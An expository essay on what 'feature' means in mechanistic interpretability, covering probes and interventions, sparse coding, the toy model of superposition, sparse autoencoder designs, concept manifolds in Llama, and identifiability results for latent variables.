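# Features of the input and variables of the network: what a neural network feature refers to

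## Three things that "feature" can refer to

In neural network research, "feature" usually means a unit of meaning that a researcher finds in a network, such as a feature for fur in an image classifier or a feature for French in a language model. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such units, tries to explain what a trained network does by working out the computations inside it. The field inherited the word from older machine learning. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that features there were attributes taken directly from the input data. Today the word can mean a property of the input, a hidden cause in the process that produced the data, or a variable that the network computes with, so a claim about a feature can be true in one sense and false in another.

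### Layers, activations and directions

A network passes its input, x, through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the resulting list on. Training sets the weights. The list a layer produces for x is that layer's activations, h(x). If the input is a photograph, x is its pixel values. In a language model, x is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one list of activations per token. Later layers turn h(x) into an output, such as a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next token.

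A list of d activations is also a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space. A direction is a vector v in that space. The projection of the activations onto v, written v·h(x), is a single number, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With activations (2, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A single neuron is the special case in which v has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

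Researchers pay so much attention to directions because layers work by weighted sums. If a layer stores a quantity along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can read it in one step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to store features as directions. A layer may also hold more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles, which is called superposition. Researchers often search for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild activations from a few active elements of a large learned dictionary.

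A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled quantity from a network's activations. To probe for "this photograph shows a cat", a researcher runs labelled photographs through the network, records the activations h(x) for each, and fits a vector w and an offset b so that w·h(x) + b is high for cats and low for everything else. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and judges the probe by its score on photographs that weren't used to fit it.

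An intervention is a change made to the activations during a run to see its effect on the output. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction, removes the projection onto it, or swaps in activations from a run on a different input, and the later layers compute from the altered values. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that probes and interventions estimate different quantities. A probe measures an association between the activations and a label, which can be strong even when changing the activations has no effect on the output. An intervention measures p(output | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the experimenter set the activations to h′ directly instead of using an input that produces them.

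### From the world to the output

The things that "feature" can refer to sit at different points along one chain:

z → x = g(z) → h(x) → output

A photograph of an animal depends on the animal's species, its pose, its distance from the camera and the light. These are latent variables, written together as z, which are the hidden variables of the process that produces the data. The function g, which here covers biology and the physics of light and lenses, maps z to the pixels x. The network receives only the pixels, not the species or the other latent variables.

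An input property is any function of the input x, whether or not any network computes it. Examples are the texture of the fur in the picture, the share of green pixels, and the brightness of the pixel in the top left corner.

A network variable is a quantity that the network computes and that its later layers use to produce the output. For example, the image classifier ResNet-50 scores each of 1,000 labels by projecting its last activations onto a learned direction for that label and adding an offset, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction. The score for "tabby cat" is a network variable. It is a number, say 7.3, not an animal or a patch of fur. The definition requires that later layers use the quantity because activations also contain statistical patterns that no later computation depends on. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq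 (2025) call the quantities that later layers use "features of the model" and the statistical patterns "features of the activations".

Moving from one meaning to another has some mathematical justification. Activations are functions of the input x, so every network variable is trivially an input property in the wide sense, though usually one without a name. The converse is false, since most input properties play no part in any given network. Latent variables are upstream of x and need not be functions of it.

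In ordinary photographs, a cat has a cat's fur and outline and gets a high cat score, so it hardly matters which of these "feature" refers to. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated them in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to give a photograph of a cat the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the original picture as a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence and the repainted one as an Indian elephant with 63.9%. Over 1,280 such images, counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the network chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while human observers chose the shape 95.9% of the time. An animal's species normally determines both its coat and its outline. In the repainted images no single animal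 accounts for both, and the network's score mostly followed the texture.

### Four claims about one variable

"The network has a feature for species" can stand for any of four claims. They get progressively stronger, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that species is a real cause of the data. This is a claim about the world, so experiments on a network can't test it. The evidence for it comes from knowing how the data was produced, ideally from changing z and watching x change. The biology of species is not in doubt, and the programmer who generates synthetic images knows their causes by construction. For text, it is often unclear whether politeness is a variable that helped produce a sentence or a summary that readers apply afterwards. Causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover hidden causes from data, assumes that z exists. Joshi and colleagues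 point out that work in mechanistic interpretability usually does not assume this.

A further claim is that z can be recovered from x, meaning that some function of the input returns z, at least nearly always. This fails wherever g sends different causes to the same data. An animal's true size and its distance from the camera both shape the photograph, yet against an empty sky a small animal nearby and a large one far away can leave the same outline. The evidence to look for is a decoder of any kind, human or machine, that gets z right from x alone, checked against labels from some other source such as a DNA test. One success settles the matter. A failure settles little, because a better decoder may exist. (Identifiability asks for more: that the distribution of the observed data, without labels, should fix the latent variables up to changes such as reordering and rescaling.)

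Then comes the claim that z is decodable from h, which is what a probe tests. It implies recoverability from x, for a reason that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, spell out. Mutual information, I(Z; X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Z. If an animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the uncertainty is one bit, and a photograph that settles the question carries one bit about species. Processing can lose information but cannot add any, so

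I(Z; h(X)) ≤ I(Z; X).

If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations h(x) hold exactly as much information about a property z as the input x does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is a mild assumption for language models that compute a vector for each word in its context. An untrained network with random weights can also satisfy it. On this reading, if we find that the activations contain information about species, we learn something about the photographs but nothing about the network.

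For that reason, "decodable" is informative only relative to a limited kind of probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of a representation that assigns every sentence its own integer. The integers keep all the information in the sentences, but no small classifier could use them. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend the most accurate probe one can find, however complex, since it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. That is sound advice for measuring information, but it doesn't help identify what the network has made easy to read, and they grant that "ease of extraction" still needs a formal definition. Their experiments also show how much of a probe's success can come from the input. They compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with a control that ignores a word's context, and BERT was better at naming parts of speech in only five of eleven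 languages.

The strongest claim is that the network computes with z. A probe cannot establish this, however accurate it is. The evidence has to include an intervention whose effect fits what z means. For example, if the encoding of species is changed from cat to dog, the outputs that depend on species should change to match. Just any change in the output is not enough, since random damage to the activations changes outputs too. Object shape is an example of a variable that can be decodable without being used. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann et al., 2019) treats how far a classifier represents shape and how much shape contributes to its decisions as separate questions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) sums up this line of work, reporting that shape is present in the deeper layers but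 not consistently used for classification.

Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, using the example of a model refusing a harmful request. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer, because an earlier layer may hold some other quantity that drives both the activations and the refusal. Suppose changing the activations at that layer also makes the model refuse. This shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that this is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Joshi and colleagues think much of the field writes as if a model has a concept when the experiment has shown only that a probe predicts a label.

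### The word in the literature

The ambiguity appears in standard works. Elhage and colleagues describe networks as representing "features of the input" as "directions in activation space", so features belong to the data and directions to the network. When they generate artificial data for their experiments, the numbers stand in for the "true underlying features of our task", which is close to the idea of latent variables. They also introduce the same numbers as the activations of an "idealized, disentangled larger model", which makes them network variables. This does no harm in a toy model, because the experimenters stipulate that all three coincide, but for a real network it is a hypothesis that they do.

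Surveys of the field divide in a similar way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a "human-interpretable input property that is encoded in LM activations". For example, given the token "dog", a model may extract "animal" and "has four legs". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a "geometric structure in the model's activation space" that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

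Two networks can share a feature under Rai and colleagues' definition, since both can encode the same property of the input, but under Barez and colleagues' definition each network has its own features, and deleting the network deletes them. The definitions also require different evidence, because a successful probe would go a long way towards establishing a feature in the sense of an encoded property, whereas establishing a causally relevant structure also requires an intervention. Two groups using different definitions could therefore run the same probe on the same model and get the same accuracy, and one could correctly report that it had found a feature while the other correctly reported that it had not.

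Some authors have restricted the term. Geirhos and colleagues reserve "feature" for what a network has learned and use "cue" for properties of objects, but this convention did not spread.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind have long distinguished between the vehicle of a representation and its content, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron, a direction or a pattern of activity. The content is the external condition it represents, such as an object, a property or a relation. In an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Iwan Williams compares the vehicle to the lines on a map and the content to the territory. Researchers who ask which layer and direction carry information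 about cats are asking about vehicles. They may need different experiments to learn whether the network represents cats or only furry-looking things, which is a question about content.

In the vocabulary used here, network variables are vehicles, while latent variables and input properties are both candidates for content. The distinction between vehicles and content separates the network from what lies outside it, but it does not determine which of the things outside a given vehicle stands for. Williams and colleagues point out that something has to make a representation about cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things", and identifying the vehicle does not explain what does.

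The dispute over texture shows how hard it is to tell which input property a variable tracks, even when everyone can locate the variable, as with the cat score in a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such scores follow texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the repainted images were a poor test, because the added texture included fragments of contour and covered the background as well as the animal. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape but leaves texture intact, it kept 28%. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

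The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. By their own measurements, the smoothing removed about half of the texture signal, while the shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape signal, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a network that loses only a fifth of its accuracy under that much smoothing does not depend on fine texture as heavily as the earlier result suggested.

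How we describe the network's mistakes depends on what the feature represents. If the elephant score represents the species, the network misrepresents a cat with elephant skin. If it represents a certain texture, the network is correct, and whoever named the label made the error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation among the conditions for representation, and we cannot apply that condition until we determine what the score represents.

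A network's architecture does not determine which properties of an image its cat score responds to. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images whose textures they had replaced with those of randomly chosen paintings, the share of its decisions based on shape rose from 22% to 81%. The retrained network still computes its cat score at the same point and under the same label, and both networks would give the same answer on most ordinary cat photographs.

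## Sparse latent variables as the premise of superposition and dictionary learning

The search for features as directions usually rests on the assumption that many hidden causes can shape the data, but only a few are at work in any one example. Researchers call a variable sparse if it is zero most of the time. Whether a photograph shows the Eiffel Tower is a sparse variable because very few do, while the brightness of the light is not sparse because every photograph has some. The assumption goes back to research on vision in the 1990s. It now supports the claims that neural networks can store more features than they have dimensions and that sparse autoencoders can find those features.

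### Sparse coding of images

In 1996 two psychologists at Cornell University, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled small patches of photographs as weighted sums of patterns. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, wrote the model with an explicit term for noise:

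x = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₖφₖ + ε

Here x is the list of pixel values in a patch and ε is random noise. Each φᵢ is a dictionary vector, a pattern the size of the patch, and its weight aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. All patches share the same dictionary, but each has its own weights, most of which should be at or near zero. In the notation x = g(z), the weights are the latent variables and g adds up the weighted patterns.

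Olshausen and Field's algorithm learns the patterns from unlabelled images. Leaving out a scaling constant, it minimises

E = ‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

The squared error measures how badly the weighted sum reproduces the patch. The other term penalises the use of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. S can be the absolute value, and two other functions gave similar results. For each patch, the algorithm finds the weights that minimise E with the dictionary held fixed. It then adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

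Lewicki and Olshausen show what the charge amounts to as a claim about causes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and each weight independently follows a Laplace distribution, P(aᵢ) ∝ exp(−θ|aᵢ|), which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. By Bayes's rule the most probable weights for a patch are then those that minimise

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² / 2σ² + θ Σ |aᵢ|.

This is the same objective up to a constant factor. Anyone who uses an absolute-value penalty is in effect assuming that the causes are independent of one another and rarely active. If the weights were Gaussian instead, the model would also be Gaussian and could describe only the correlations between pairs of pixels in images.

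Those correlations miss most of what matters in a picture. Principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which data varies most, relies on them entirely. Olshausen and Field therefore got components that looked the same from natural images and from noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail but no edges. Their companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), explains why they expected sparse structure. Natural images concentrate their energy in compact, localised structures such as edges, so Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to describe any one image.

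They first tried the algorithm on artificial images made from a few known components at a time, and it recovered the components, including ones that overlapped. They then trained 192 dictionary vectors on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the vectors had become small oriented patterns, each with its own position, angle and scale. These patterns resemble the patterns of light that drive simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, the situation later described as superposition.

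We should be careful about reading causes into this result, because the penalty pushes weights towards zero whatever the data looks like. Their kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, was already 7 with a dictionary of random patterns, and training raised it to 20. The increase suggests that natural images have structure that a sparse code can exploit. But an edge at a certain position is a property of the patch, and a tree trunk or a rock in sunlight produced it. The formula also requires contributions to add up, whereas objects hide one another. The learned patterns describe the input well, but calling them latent variables requires a further argument.

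### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues start from sparse variables and study how a small network stores them when it has fewer dimensions than variables. Their list of n variables, x, corresponds to z in the notation used here. Each entry is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the entries are independent of each other. Each entry also has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its error in the training loss.

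The network compresses the n entries into m numbers, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores entry i. To rebuild the entries, the network multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix, adds an offset b, and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the importance-weighted squared error, summed over examples:

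L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The smallest case, with two entries and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The network can store the entries in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and h = x₁ − x₂. With b = 0, the reconstruction is ReLU(h) for the first entry and ReLU(−h) for the second. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the input (0, 0.5) gives h = −0.5, and both are reconstructed exactly. The reconstruction is wrong only when both entries are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and is reconstructed as (0.3, 0). Without the ReLU, even (0.8, 0) would be reconstructed as (0.8, −0.8), so a linear network never gains by sharing a dimension.

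Let p = 1 − S be the probability that an entry is active, and let both entries be equally important. If the network keeps only the first entry and always outputs the average for the second, its expected error is p/3 − p²/4. If the entries share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the expected error is about 0.0160 without sharing and 0.0008 with sharing, which is nearly twenty times lower.

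In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 entries and 5 dimensions, with each entry 30% less important than the one before. A linear version of the network stored only the five most important entries. The ReLU version did the same when every entry was always active. As the entries became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important entries overlapped first, in opposite pairs like the one above. Then the more important entries overlapped too, and other arrangements replaced the pairs. A model with 80 entries and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

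This shows that the benefits of superposition can outweigh its drawbacks if a network needs many sparse variables. The toy model can't show whether those variables are hidden causes of the data, because x stands for both the latent variables and the variables of an ideal network. The network receives the latent variables directly as its input, with no g in between, and is trained to return each of them separately.

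A language model receives tokens, and its training loss measures only how well it predicts the next one. Extending the toy model to such a network requires assuming that the network infers the latent variables from the text and represents them separately. Sparse latent variables also don't guarantee sparse network variables. If a network variable is the sum of 100 independent latent variables, each active in 5% of examples, it is nonzero in 99.4% of examples. A dense latent variable can also correspond to a sparse network variable. Every day has a weekday, but the variable "it is Tuesday" is zero six days out of seven.

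The choice of loss can also affect whether a neuron responds to more than one cause. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a single neuron, either on or off, must distinguish four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts that token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always divides its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two causes gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error, the loss in the toy model, doesn't necessarily create this incentive.

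Elhage and colleagues are cautious about all this and write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". (In the same paper they also study correlated variables, which the network sometimes merges.)

### From images to activations

Sparse autoencoders apply Olshausen and Field's model to a different kind of data. The activations of a network take the place of the image patch:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

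Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, and fᵢ is the activation of that dictionary element, which is zero for most inputs. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 elements on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 elements most closely. Their autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + bₑ)
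ĥ = W_d f + b

where the columns of W_d are the directions, each of length 1. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The autoencoder's loss has the same two terms as the 1996 objective, a reconstruction error and a penalty on activity. Olshausen and Field's algorithm searches for the best coefficients for each image, which can take many steps, while the autoencoder computes them in one pass through a single layer. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger search might recover quantities from the activations that the network itself cannot access. The same concern applies equally to powerful probes.

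In sparse coding, the sparse coefficients stand for latent variables that cause the data, whereas in a sparse autoencoder they stand for whatever sparse quantities add up to the activations. Bricken and colleagues connect the two by citing "a long-standing hypothesis that many natural latent variables in the world are sparse", and add that the few features already known in language models look very sparse. They argue that sparse causes in the world lead to sparse variables in the network, which the network can represent in superposition and a sparse dictionary can recover.

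The loss depends only on the activations, not on the causes of the text or the network's output, so it doesn't test the middle step. Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in this, because effects on the output can later serve as an independent check of the dictionary elements. They take no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of such features or the features are a convenient description.

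The method can work if the premise is true, as *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, demonstrated early on. The researchers drew random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and added up a few at a time to make artificial activations. To make the data more realistic, they gave the directions unequal frequencies and let some tend to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the sums. To measure recovery, they found the learned direction most similar to each true one and averaged the similarities.

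To the researchers' slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely for penalties across nearly a tenfold range and for dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set. When the penalty was too low, however, it could reconstruct the activations well and still get the directions wrong, so a good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary is right. In a small six-layer language model, the indirect signs of success looked different enough from those in the artificial case that the researchers called for more experiments.

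Like the artificial images of 1996, this was a test of the algorithm on data that satisfied the premise by design. It could have shown that sparse autoencoders fail even then, and it's useful to know that this one didn't. It gives no evidence that the activations of real networks are sums of a few independent directions. (Other synthetic tests have been less favourable.)

### Dense and nested variables

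Some variables behind a text are probably always present. Every passage has a language, some degree of formality and a position in its document. The argument for superposition does not apply to variables like these, because when the input entries in the toy model were always active, the network stored no more of them than it had dimensions.

Dense variables are also harder to find. Elhage and colleagues observe that when all entries are equally important and always active, no particular set of directions is special any more, and the network stores the entries in arbitrary directions. The Gaussian case in Lewicki and Olshausen's framework is similar, since only covariances would be left to learn from. Sparsity therefore has two jobs in the theory. It makes the sharing of dimensions affordable, and it leaves a trace in the activations from which a dictionary can pick out individual directions.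 (Whether that trace determines the latent variables uniquely depends on further conditions.)

A sparse autoencoder can put the constant part of a dense variable into its offset b, but representing the variation incurs the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, on almost every token. Leaving the variable out can therefore lower the training loss, as can splitting it into pieces that are each active only some of the time. The learned dictionary would then contain sparse elements but none for the variable itself.

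Nested variables cause a different problem. Every dog is an animal, so "dog" is never active without "animal", which violates the assumption of independence. Suppose a network represents a dog as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each variable. An autoencoder with an element for each direction needs two activations of 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a single element pointing halfway between them needs one activation of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the dog perfectly, so training favours the merged element. If the dictionary has room for a merged element for every kind of animal, it may have no element for "animal" itself, even though the network computes that variable.

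### Each autoencoder assumes an arrangement

Even among rarely active variables, the autoencoder's design affects which ones it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call the set of activations on which a dictionary element is active its receptive field. An element represents a concept cleanly only if its receptive field covers that concept's activations and no others. The encoder determines which shapes a receptive field can have. With a ReLU, an element is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from all others.

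They compare three common designs: the ReLU autoencoder described above; JumpReLU, which also sets small positive values to zero; and TopK, which keeps the k largest values and discards the rest. They also add their own design, SpaDE, which computes the distance from the activations to a set of learned prototypes.

| Design | Where an element is active | What the design assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
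| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each from the rest |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each from the rest |
| TopK | Pyramid-shaped sectors around the origin | They lie at different angles and have equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | A local region near a prototype | They lie at a distance from one another |

In one experiment, Hindupur and colleagues placed clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. They scored each element by F1, which reaches 1 only if the element is active on every point of a concept and on no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had elements that scored 1 for a cluster far from the origin, which a straight line could separate from the others, but none that scored above 0.5 for a cluster closer in and surrounded by others. SpaDE achieved a score of 1 for both clusters.

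Another experiment varied the number of dimensions that a concept fills, using five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK uses the same number of elements, k, for every input, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The 6-dimensional cluster required k = 8. The other designs used more elements for clusters with more dimensions, and their error stayed below 20% almost throughout.

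The differences also appeared in trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions, and only SpaDE had elements that matched parts of speech perfectly. In DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had elements that perfectly matched a few of ten image classes, such as the French horn and the petrol pump. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that there may be no single best design, and that switching designs may reveal some concepts and lose others.

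I would not take the clusters as a refutation of the sparse-sum picture, though.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas superposition concerns several features that are active at once and add up. SpaDE's success on well-separated clusters is also expected from its design. The experiments do support the narrower claim that the lack of an element for a concept in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

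### Continuous variables

Temperature, age and the time of year vary continuously, and the time of year is also cyclical. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, represents such variables. They wrote template sentences, changed only one variable at a time, and plotted the activations at layer 19. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week lay on a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness.

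The network also uses these shapes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the probabilities of the output tokens changed smoothly to match, as expected from the variable's meaning.

To accommodate such shapes they generalise the sparse sum. The activations are still a sum of a few active parts, but each part is now a point on a manifold:

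h = Σ mᵢ, where i runs over the few active concepts and mᵢ lies on manifold i

If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual model of one direction per feature. The generalisation keeps the premise that few concepts are active at once but drops the one that each concept is a single number along a fixed direction. Bhalla and colleagues treat it as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

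Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder could represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed group of elements spans the space that contains the manifold, and their activations vary smoothly as the represented value changes. In shattering, separate elements each cover a different part of the manifold. In dilution, many redundant elements overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. They trained TopK autoencoders on artificial activations, each made by adding together points from a few of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best when the autoencoder used about four elements per input, and it got worse with fewer or more.

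The researchers trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the designs achieved compact capture. Reconstructions of a manifold kept improving as they added elements well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is a sign of dilution. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some elements that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

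Grouping the elements afterwards can recover some of the lost shape. Grouping them by direction worked poorly, because elements that cover different parts of one manifold can point in different directions. A statistical model of which elements are active together and which exclude one another separated colours, days and temperatures more cleanly. It also revealed a group that nobody had looked for, concerning measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this a workaround, because elements that respond to a mixture of things make the groups less distinct.

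Dictionary learning can produce sparse elements for a continuous latent variable even though the variable is not sparse. For example, the process that produced the text contains a weekday variable, and the interventions indicate that the network computes with a position on a loop. A separate variable for Tuesday may therefore exist only in the autoencoder, even though the element that is active only for Tuesday has a clear label and may pass every test of interpretability.

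## When a network must recover the data's latent variables

The best reason for using the word "feature" for both the data's latent variables and what a network computes comes from a group of theorems. They show that if the data arose in a certain way, a network can make the best possible predictions only by recovering the latent variables, at least in a scrambled form. The theorems need conditions on how the data arose because, without them, many different sets of latent variables fit the same data equally well.

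### Two explanations of the same test scores

Suppose every observation y is a weighted sum of latent variables, y = Az. For any invertible matrix M, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out,

y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z).

The matrix AM and the variables M⁻¹z produce the same data as A and z, so someone who sees only y has no reason to prefer either pair.

Assuming that the latent variables are independent rules out most choices of M, but not all. Imagine students who take a maths test and a reading test. Numerical ability z₁ and verbal ability z₂ are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Measured from the average, the scores are

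maths = 2z₁ + z₂
reading = z₁ + 2z₂

Now take a rival account with a general ability, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and a leaning towards reading, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2:

maths = (3u₁ − u₂)/√2
reading = (3u₁ + u₂)/√2

Both accounts give each student the same scores. The new variables are also independent and Gaussian, because (u₁, u₂) is (z₁, z₂) rotated by 45° and rotation doesn't change the joint density. That density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on distance from the origin. On either account, each test has variance 5 and the two tests have covariance 4, and these values fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. So even the scores of a million students wouldn't show whether there are two separate abilities or one general ability and a leaning. Rotating by other angles gives further accounts.

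### What removes the ambiguity, and when it returns

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the ambiguity by assuming that the sources are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. Suppose each ability is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When the two abilities are equal, general ability is √2 or −√2 and the leaning is 0. When they differ, general ability is 0 and the leaning is √2 or −√2. These rival variables are still uncorrelated but not independent, so an algorithm that looks for independent sources rejects them. For weighted sums like these, ICA recovers the sources up to their order, scale and sign.

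Sparsity can also make the latent variables recoverable, even when they outnumber the observed dimensions. If only numerical ability is active, z = (1, 0), the rival account has two active variables, u = (0.71, −0.71), so a preference for fewer active variables selects z. The matrix A must also map different sparse lists to different observations. Suppose two different lists with at most k active entries each gave the same observation. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and A would send it to zero. If no 2k columns of A are linearly dependent, this can't happen, and each observation has only one explanation with k or fewer active variables. This guarantee assumes A is known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that to learn A as well, the data must be sparse and contain enough different combinations of active variables.

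Photographs and texts are not weighted sums of their causes. If g can be any nonlinear function, the independence of the sources is no longer enough to recover them, even if they are non-Gaussian, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this for methods that try to learn a separate variable for each latent variable.

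The rotation explains why. Convert each latent variable to its percentile, and then to the Gaussian value at that percentile. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables and reverse the conversion. The new variables F(z) have the same distribution as z and are just as independent, but each of them depends on all the old ones. A different generating function, g∘F⁻¹, turns them into the same data:

x = g(z) = (g∘F⁻¹)(F(z)).

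No method given only x can distinguish the two processes, however much data it has. But the theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real ones may have structure that favours the true variables. Labels, or a next token to predict, provide further information, which the results for trained networks rely on.

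### Two networks with the same predictions

Like ResNet-50, most classifiers and language models end by projecting their last activations h(x) onto a learned vector w_c for each label or token c. The predicted probabilities are

p(c | x) = exp(w_c·h(x)) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h(x)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked what two such networks must have in common if they give the same probabilities for every input. Let the second network have activations h′ and vectors w′. Dividing the probability of label a by that of label b cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

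(w_a − w_b)·h(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)·h′(x).

Each pair of labels gives one equation of this kind. If the layer has d activations, d pairs with linearly independent differences are enough to solve for h(x). The solution is h(x) = Bh′(x), where B is the same invertible matrix for every input, so the two networks' activations hold the same information and differ only by a linear map.

The proof needs at least d + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 language model has 768 activations in its last layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has enough labels. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 activations and only 1,000 labels. The label differences span at most 999 dimensions, so the theorem does not cover the other 1,049.

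Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences to see how close real networks come to this result. After the best linear alignment, the last layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since the models differ in width and don't make identical predictions, but the results fit the pattern it suggests. This pattern also means that the guarantee is weakest for the middle layers, where interpretability researchers often look for features.

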